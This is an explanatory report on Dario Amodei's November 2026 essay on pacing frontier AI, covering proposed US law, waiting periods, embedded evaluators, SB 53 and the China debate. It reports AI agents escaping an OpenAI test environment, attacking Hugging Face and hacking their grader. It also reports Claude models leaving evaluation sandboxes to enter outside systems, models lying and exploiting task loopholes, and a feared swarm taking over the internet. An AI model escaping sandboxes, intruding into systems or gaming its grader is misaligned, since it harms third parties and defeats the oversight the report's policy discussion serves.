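# Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2": the proposed AI law, the waiting period and Anthropic's own delays

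## From the September essay to the November essay

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. On November 30, 2026, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of more than 4,000 words in which he sketches a US law on AI safety and describes Anthropic's delays to its own work. It continues his September 12 essay, in which he argued that the companies building the most powerful AI, including Anthropic, had to slow down.

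Amodei began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. By 2016 he was working on the technology's risks, and he writes that the lack of easy answers made him ask whether he should be in the field. Anthropic, now about six years old, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its shares have been on the stock market since November 19, and it sells the products whose progress Amodei wants to slow. The law he proposes would bind both Anthropic and its competitors.

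The frontier of the title is the highest level of capability that AI models have reached so far, and a frontier model is one at or near that level. Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from a vast body of data. Later stages shape its behaviour and sharpen particular skills. The developer's own staff and systems then usually start using the model, which is called internal deployment, before or without any release to the public. General release comes when the developer makes the model available to customers and everyone else. The difference matters for regulation because a model can affect the world well before its release. AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, as Amodei noted in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so a new model can help build its successor before customers have access to it.

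Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. It is separate from capability, so a very capable model may still be poorly aligned and complete a task by means nobody wanted, such as breaking into the software that grades its answers. Amodei calls his remedy pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping development, so that work on alignment and security can keep up.

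### The September essay

Amodei proposed a regulator before he called for a slower pace. In the June essay he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outside bodies test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. Until then Anthropic had mainly backed transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei acknowledged in June that stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but he advised against acting too early.

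Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to grow more slowly.

One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, he wrote, mainly because models had become better at helping to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Amodei feared that, if left unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems it produced.

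The other was an incident in July. A large group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own by operating software) got out of a test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei also describes them as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group.

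Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried about a later swarm with the same misalignment and greater capabilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Some news reports shortened this to a takeover in as little as six months. His claim was weaker, because he described what a swarm could do, presented it as a worry and gave no probability. It is still specific enough to check, and the period he named begins in March 2027.

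He also refused to treat the incident as OpenAI's problem alone. Disclosures from two other companies partly support him. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei called these other incidents less severe.

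His plan had three steps, and he said that companies and governments need not take them strictly in order.

Each frontier company would give a team of outside assessors, called **embedded evaluators**, ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They could also publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. According to newsletter writer Michael Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026), the company may redact only for reasons of security, law, commerce or third-party confidentiality, and the evaluators may say publicly when a redaction mattered. Amodei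 cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work on a bank's premises. He thought the other steps depended on this one, because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody outside can verify it. Anthropic committed to it immediately and unilaterally.

**Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked for government mediation and, in a footnote, an antitrust waiver. He weighed two kinds of limit. A regulator could cap the inputs to AI progress, such as the compute used in training or the use of AI models in AI research, or it could set checkpoints based on what models can do. In his example, a model able to defeat common sandboxing (the sealed-off computing environments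 in which developers test their systems) would need certified alignment properties before release. According to Parekh, Amodei preferred checkpoints and thought input caps were easier to game.

**Coordination with China.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Amodei described four possible agreements, from easiest to hardest. He thought the first, a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, was feasible. The second was testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The third was a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. The fourth was a full pause, which he thought unlikely any time soon.

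The second and third steps depend on each other. Amodei accepted that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slow by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. An agreement with China could loosen that constraint, and so could a longer lead, which is why he paired his call for restraint with a call to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

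### From September 12 to November 30

Public attention was already high when the essay appeared. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, had quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's rivals responded the same day. Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

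These men had endorsed the general direction, but only Altman made a commitment. He said that OpenAI, too, would admit outside evaluators, and that work on safety need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk's three words committed him to nothing, and Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, as Berkowitz noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had disagreed two days earlier. Anthropic asked for more than voluntary restraint. On the day of the essay, its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law under which the government would test frontier models and could block unsafe ones.

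The government's answer came on September 29, when President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The name follows an executive order of the same day, in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Amodei, Musk and Huang signed, as did Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The text fills a single page, with a second for the signatures. According to Mascellino, it calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

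- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

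The signatories also agreed to meet regularly about standards and left open the possibility of later codifying the measures in law. The accord currently creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

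In November Amodei wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry" to his own embedded evaluators. That is true of the third layer, though an auditor who assesses a company's controls could have far less access than an employee. The accord does not address the central point of the September essay, because none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models, and this may be why Huang could sign it.

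Diplomacy with China produced less. When China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (October 2, 2026).

Anthropic kept its own promise on October 15, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. On November 5 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the change,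 as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The estimate supports Amodei's claim that AI had begun to speed up its own development, but outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

By the time the second essay appeared on November 30, Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and a federal AI law looked more plausible than it had in September.

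### What changed between the two essays

| Subject | September 12 | November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic promises to admit them and asks governments to require the same of its rivals | METR works inside Anthropic; a law would require evaluators at every frontier company |
| AI that improves AI | A speed limit is one possible agreement with China, and a difficult one | US law would impose a waiting period before a new frontier model may be used to improve later ones; Anthropic tries a wait of 14 days |
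| Pace of the whole industry | Companies coordinate, with government help and an antitrust waiver | An agency could block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities |
| China | One of three steps | None of the five principles |

Amodei restates the September plan near the start of the November essay, with a change to the second step. It originally called for "frontier AI companies within democratic countries" to coordinate with each other, and now calls for "democratic governments and industry" to "work together to govern the pace of AI". This makes government a partner rather than a helper, and the rest of the essay expands its role further. The core of the essay is a list of five principles for legislation: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. By full recursive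 self-improvement, Amodei means the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

Amodei had already proposed government testing in June, before either essay. He then wanted the government to be able to block a model's deployment. The November version extends to training and internal use. As Parekh explains in a second newsletter, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), developers would have to assess every frontier model when its training or internal use begins, and the government could stop a training run. Automated AI research, which in June was one of four dangers for testers to look for, now has its own principle.

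The speed limit is the principle that changed most between the two essays. In September it was one of four possible agreements with Beijing, third in order of difficulty. In November Amodei asks Congress to enact one without waiting for Beijing. This makes the idea much easier to carry out, but it also removes one of the arguments for it. In September he argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage, but he was describing a treaty that would slow both sides. A waiting period that binds only American companies uses up some of their lead, and by his own earlier reasoning that lead limits how long the wait can be.

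The two essays take a similar approach to pacing the industry as a whole. Parekh writes in December that Amodei had floated both compute caps and capability thresholds in September and "now prefers" thresholds, but Parekh's own September summary already has Amodei leaning towards capability checkpoints and calling the alternative more gameable. The November essay adds a qualified government agency to apply the thresholds, with the power to act against a model's training as well as its release.

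Parts of the November essay have no counterpart in the three steps. Amodei now takes a position on preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. He wants a federal act to set mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's delays are also new. In September the company had committed to outside scrutiny, which does not by itself slow development. By November 30 it had put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, paused some releases, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

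Amodei writes less about coordination with China in November than he did in September. In September it was a full step of his plan, with four levels of agreement and an analogy to arms control. In November it gets part of a sentence in his summary of the old plan, alongside "holding the line on export controls", and a footnote that applauds the White House for the hotline. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei returns to China briefly later in the essay, arguing that the United States has other means of slowing China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The three bills Amodei endorses in that passage, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, are all meant to keep advanced chip technology from China. Trump's refusal to work with Beijing on safety is a likely reason for the change. Another likely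 reason is the audience, since Congress can pass export controls by itself but cannot negotiate a treaty.

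## The argument for slowing down without stopping

Amodei is arguing against both President Trump and his allies, who see no good reason to slow AI down, and some researchers who share Amodei's fears but want the companies to stop. Amodei's position between them requires five claims to all be true: that careful developers can make the risk small, that other companies will copy them, that researchers could make good use of an extra year or two, that a pause would do more harm than good, and that only a law can slow every company at once.

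### Risk as a result of choices

Amodei thinks the probability of an AI disaster depends on what developers do. People used to imagine it as fixed, he writes, like a throw of "grim cosmic dice". Whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built AI would also help defend against AI that others build carelessly. Nobody can bring the risks to zero, he writes, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

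Almost nobody disputes that choices affect the risk, but there is dispute over whether they can make it "very small". Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers could make matters much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But he doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

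Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, make a fuller case for that doubt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They point out that automated training sets the hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can adjust these by hand to give the model a particular goal. Developers have not stopped current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. The researchers expect much harder problems to appear only once models are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, Amodei's comparison of frontier models to aircraft fails, because aviation became safe largely by learning from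 crashes.

Amodei does not think the danger is small now. Scher and colleagues cite his earlier estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That estimate is consistent with his belief that good choices would make the risk very small, but those choices would have to reduce it a lot. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody can build AI safely, but he does not say there what evidence would persuade it.

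### The Race to the Top

One careful company does little good if the others are careless. Amodei's answer is the **Race to the Top**, in which a company adopts responsible practices and competition pushes its rivals to do the same. He says explicitly that this does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He describes three ways one company can influence the others. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, talented people prefer to work for responsible companies, and detailed public accounts of the risks help society supervise the whole industry.

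Amodei's main example is recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few do, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but notes that a candidate may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead the rival to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

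Amodei himself raises a more serious difficulty. A company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. Amodei says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, with many mistakes, and that its record supports the strategy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is drawing its competitors into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he does not think the first race justifies the second. He also cites Amodei's concession, in a footnote, that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in first place. This weakens the argument for staying in the lead.

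There is some evidence for both effects. Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI is the kind of imitation Amodei predicts. But METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) set that estimate beside Amodei's appeals for restraint. The acceleration has at least been estimated numerically, while the case for Anthropic's good influence rests mostly on Amodei's recollections, and nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic.

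### What researchers would do with the time

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Amodei still thinks the pause made little sense at the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking. He writes that studying them to learn about misalignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

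Current models can do all of these things, and Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, gave researchers a real case of AI agents cheating together. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment. He also wants to give the public more time to decide how society should use the technology.

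The bacteria comparison can also support the other side. If the models of 2023 were too primitive for researchers to learn much about those of 2026, the same may be true of studying the models of 2026 to learn about superintelligence. Amodei has to assume that the failures that matter already occur in a milder form. Cheating and deception plainly do, but nobody can know yet whether this holds for the problems that MIRI expects only at much higher capability.

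Even people who expect useful results from this research disagree about how long it will take. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, says he believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI.

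Amodei says a year or two could *greatly reduce* the risk, while Lifland says it would not produce *high confidence*. Both could be right, since a year of good work might halve a large risk and still leave a large one. They contradict each other only if Amodei also thinks a year or two would make the risk "very small", which is roughly what Lifland takes the November essay to imply.

### The case against a pause and the case for one

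Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", even though the argument that more time means more safety would seem to favor stopping. He gives three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

Amodei takes the benefits of AI seriously. In September he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father had died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. On this view, more people die with every year of delay. That is an argument against any slowdown, but a much stronger one against a pause of decades than against a wait of a few months.

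Amodei now uses his argument about authoritarian states only against a pause, though he once used it against slowing down too. According to Louis Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, Amodei held in January that even slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he thought a slowdown both possible and necessary. He attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the evidence of the July attack. Chinese companies had not become less competitive in the meantime. His view of what is feasible therefore depends partly on how dangerous he thinks the alternative is, and someone who rates the danger higher could conclude that a pause is feasible too.

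In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see a hand in front of them. After Amodei's September essay, Häggström likened the proposal to slowing to about 50 km/h when the only sensible thing to do was to stop the car. After the November essay, he said that 50 had been too generous and that 85 was nearer the truth.

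In the driving image, slowing down helps a driver who can see some distance ahead, because the car can then stop within that distance, but it does very little for a driver who sees nothing. Amodei thinks researchers can see something, which is why he emphasizes what current models can teach them. The image leaves out the other cars, though. Amodei's main reason for not stopping is that someone less careful would drive on, and with AI, any one car going over the edge puts everyone in danger.

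Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt all frontier developers, possibly for decades. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic steps in the run). That limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10^24. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would locate the world's AI chips and ban any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. They would also restrict research into algorithms that achieve more with the same number of chips.

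The authors admit that their plan gives up useful technology and the American lead, could expose secrets through inspections, and creates some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist, so they agree with Amodei that it is not feasible today. They wrote the treaty so that governments would have a text ready if something changed their minds.

Lifland proposes that the United States first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while their government worked to slow China down. This fallback looks much like what Amodei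 proposes now. Amodei could reply that the talks have already failed, because Trump refuses to hold them. Lifland would presumably answer that nobody has yet tested how China would respond to a pause.

### Why Amodei wants a law

Amodei argues that self-regulation fails as soon as one company defects. Suppose four companies each wait 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, and a fifth does not. The fifth company's models improve sooner and it takes customers from the others, which must then either break their promise to wait or keep losing business. A law requiring all five to wait would spare them that choice.

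Critics on opposite sides make the same reply. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, quotes David Sacks, who formerly oversaw AI policy for the Trump administration, as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic are free to slow down by themselves if they really think their models are dangerous. Sacks was challenging their sincerity, while Häggström makes the point as a moral demand. He objects that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt it unless competitors must do the same. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports a position called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and Mowshowitz and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin have answered him.

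The defection argument is a good reason to want a law, but it does not show that acting alone is useless. If a leading company stops, the frontier moves more slowly until the next company catches up, and the value of stopping depends on how long that takes. Companies can also survive a voluntary delay. As Parekh notes, OpenAI disclosed on November 30 that in September it had paused training its most capable models, though no law required it to.

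The argument is also in tension with the Race to the Top, since Amodei says that rivals copy good behaviour and also that they will exploit it. He can hold both views if he separates practices that barely burden a company from those that set it back. Admitting evaluators is a small burden and may help a company recruit. Leaving its best model out of its own research for three months slows its progress, and praise from job candidates doesn't make up for that. A law is therefore needed to impose such delays, though competition can spread less burdensome practices.

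### The China objection

American law cannot bind Chinese companies, so the problem of defection returns between countries. This is the objection that Amodei's opponents raise most often.

Trump objected to the slowdown within a day of the September essay. He told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the appeal for restraint a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Elliot Leavy sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Trump also denied that there was much to fear, saying that "negative forces" were predicting things that will not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He said the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president"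 (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

Hsiao reported that Chinese state media described the plan as an American strategy of containment. That description had some basis, since the plan also called for tighter restrictions on Chinese access to technology. European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

Amodei accepts most of Trump's premise. In September, according to Guancha, he warned that the United States would hand China a geopolitical advantage if it sharply limited its own AI expecting China to do the same, and China did not. He therefore demanded strict verification for any agreement. Both men want America to stay ahead, but Amodei is willing to give up some of its lead for safety, while Trump wants the lead to be as long as possible.

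Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, similarly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If each 90-day waiting period delayed American progress by the full 90 days, two would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a one-year lead. The real delay would be shorter because other work continues during the wait.

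Amodei says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the lead he cites, 6 to 12 months, is too short to provide that time. He therefore needs China to slow down as well, either by agreement or because it cannot get the means to go faster. Since the November essay says little about an agreement, his argument depends mainly on export controls. Lifland instead concludes from the same facts that the United States will probably need a deal, because a domestic slowdown cannot be enough if safety takes many years and the lead lasts only months.

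In reply to the China objection, Amodei argues that the United States can lengthen its lead while it slows down. He wants stricter export controls on chips, limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and better security at AI companies to prevent theft of their models. Anthropic made the case at length in a policy paper that describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies hold a commanding lead because they tightened their controls in time. In the other, they failed to do so and China competes near the frontier.

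The argument rests on computing power. According to The Decoder, the paper cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, reaches only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese models nevertheless remain close to American ones. Anthropic says this is because Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent American computing power through data centres in other countries, and copy American models by **distillation**, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, because distillation lets competitors sell cheaper versions of what it built. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July Anthropic again urged tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

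In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that what matters is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part that China produces with its own chips, data and researchers, and a part that it takes from the United States through smuggling, espionage, distillation and the direct use of American models. A slower American frontier would also slow the second part, since nobody can distil a model that does not exist yet. If this is right, a gap of eight months today might shrink quite slowly during an American slowdown. But if China makes most of its progress on its own, the gap would shrink by almost a month for every month of American delay.

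In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) questions the premise, shared by Trump and Amodei, that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would have to last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI becomes so powerful that those factors no longer count, and if it may escape human control as Amodei fears, Bauschard sees a contradiction in assuming that the United States would control its own.

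Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown lowered the chance of a disaster with American AI by 2 percentage points and raised the chance that China takes the lead by 10 points. The slowdown would be worth it only if a Chinese lead were less than a fifth as bad as the disaster. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would mean permanent dictatorship might oppose the slowdown, while someone who expects an uncomfortable rivalry would support it. Trump and Amodei have each made a judgement of this kind without publishing the figures behind it.

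### The three chip bills

Amodei asks Congress to pass three bills that address different weaknesses in the current controls. As introduced, the bills contain the following provisions.

The **MATCH Act** concerns the machines that make chips. American export controls are much less effective if a Chinese factory can buy similar equipment from the Netherlands or Japan, where several of the most important manufacturers are based. The bill would press allied governments to match the American restrictions, and would extend American controls to their companies' products if they did not. It would work slowly, because it would limit the chips China can make in future years but not the ones it already owns.

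The **AI Overwatch Act** concerns exports of advanced AI chips to China that the US government itself allows. It would treat them much like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving them, and Congress could vote to block them. The bill would therefore matter most under a president who wants to allow the sales.

The **Chip Security Act** would address smuggling by requiring exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification and to tell the Commerce Department if chips turned up where they shouldn't be. Currently, a buyer in a third country can resell chips to China with little risk that the American seller will notice.

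All three bills are about hardware. A Chinese company that rents computing power in another country has imported nothing, which is why Amodei lists remote access as a separate problem. Distillation requires only an account and a large number of questions. tilmanr and Schaeffer think it deserves particular attention because it may contribute a great deal to Chinese models and is comparatively easy to reduce. During Amodei's waiting period, an American company could also be selling access to a new model that it was not yet allowed to use to build better ones, while a Chinese company used the model's answers for that purpose.

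Mowshowitz supports the three bills and connects them with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues that Congress should leave such additions out of the act, which he says would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Nvidia has an interest in the same outcome, and Parekh writes that Huang and Amodei have been on opposite sides over China all year. Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, three days after Amodei's essay came out.

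### Disputes about facts and disputes about acceptable risk

Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about facts. They disagree about how many years alignment will take, and research will gradually show who is closer to right. How an American slowdown would affect China is also a factual question, and a government could learn something about it quite soon by shutting off distillation and watching whether Chinese models fall behind. Trump's disagreement with Amodei is also partly factual, since he says the predicted disasters will not happen. An incident like the one in July, but with more capable agents, would be strong evidence against that claim. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judges that significant safety legislation is unlikely until a major incident occurs.

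Amodei and Häggström would still disagree even if they agreed on all of these facts. Häggström's rule is that a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay. The rule doesn't take into account what competitors do or the diseases that AI might cure, both of which Amodei weighs against the danger. Scher and colleagues come close to Häggström's position when they call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and many others take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

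Amodei has not said what level of risk he would accept. If "very small" means one in a million, he needs about as much certainty as Lifland does, and an extra year or two looks far too short. If it means one in fifty, his timetable is easier to believe, but he is asking the public to accept a danger that no regulator would tolerate in an airliner. The law he proposes would let an agency stop a training run over an "unacceptable risk to the public", which would force somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable.

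## Risk assessments, government testing and embedded evaluators

Developers now hold nearly all the evidence needed to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. Amodei's first three principles are mainly ways to share that evidence with outsiders. A company would have to assess its own models, submit them to outside tests, and let evaluators from other organisations work in its offices. Even Lifland, who thinks the plan does not go far enough, supports all three.

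### Risk assessments before training and internal use

Under the first principle, a company would have to complete a risk assessment each time it starts training a new frontier model, and again when it starts using one internally. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring (whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved) and security (whether somebody could steal it). The company would also have to tell the public about any serious incident the model caused. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei wants key sensitive information to go to independent evaluators, regulators or both.

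Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported such assessments for models on sale, so only the timing is new. METR argued for earlier checks in January 2025, in a post on why models can be dangerous before public deployment. The July attack on Hugging Face fits that argument, because the agents were running in an OpenAI test environment, not a customer's product.

California already requires part of this. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. For these larger developers, the law as passed in 2025 compares with Amodei's principle as follows.

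| Stage | SB 53 | Amodei's first principle |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts | No separate assessment | Risk assessment |
| Internal use | The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | Risk assessment each time internal use of a new frontier model starts |
| Public release | The developer publishes a report on the model, with a summary of its risk assessments | Anthropic has long supported an assessment at this stage |
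| Serious incident | Confidential report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Public disclosure, with sensitive details going to evaluators or regulators |

The biggest difference, in the last row, is how much the public learns about incidents and how soon. Californians do not see the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law, and will get only an anonymised summary once a year from 2027. Amodei's rule would let customers, journalists and rival companies learn of an incident soon enough to react. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that disclosing errors would change how companies behave and increase the demand for regulation.

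How much anyone learns will depend on the definition of "serious". SB 53 mostly counts incidents that kill or injure people, along with cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack injured nobody, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it would qualify. Europe has already had this problem with its AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a hosting service for Ruby code. OpenAI also has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about which incidents the Act covers may be partly to blame.

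A definition limited to cases with casualties would miss the most useful ones. Aviation investigators learn a lot from near misses, and the AI equivalent is a model escaping from a test and doing little damage.

### Government tests and the power to block a model

Because a company that assesses its own model has a stake in the result, the second principle calls for mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. The tests would cover biological and cybersecurity dangers, loss of control and other major risks to national security. In June Amodei wanted President Trump to add such tests to his executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

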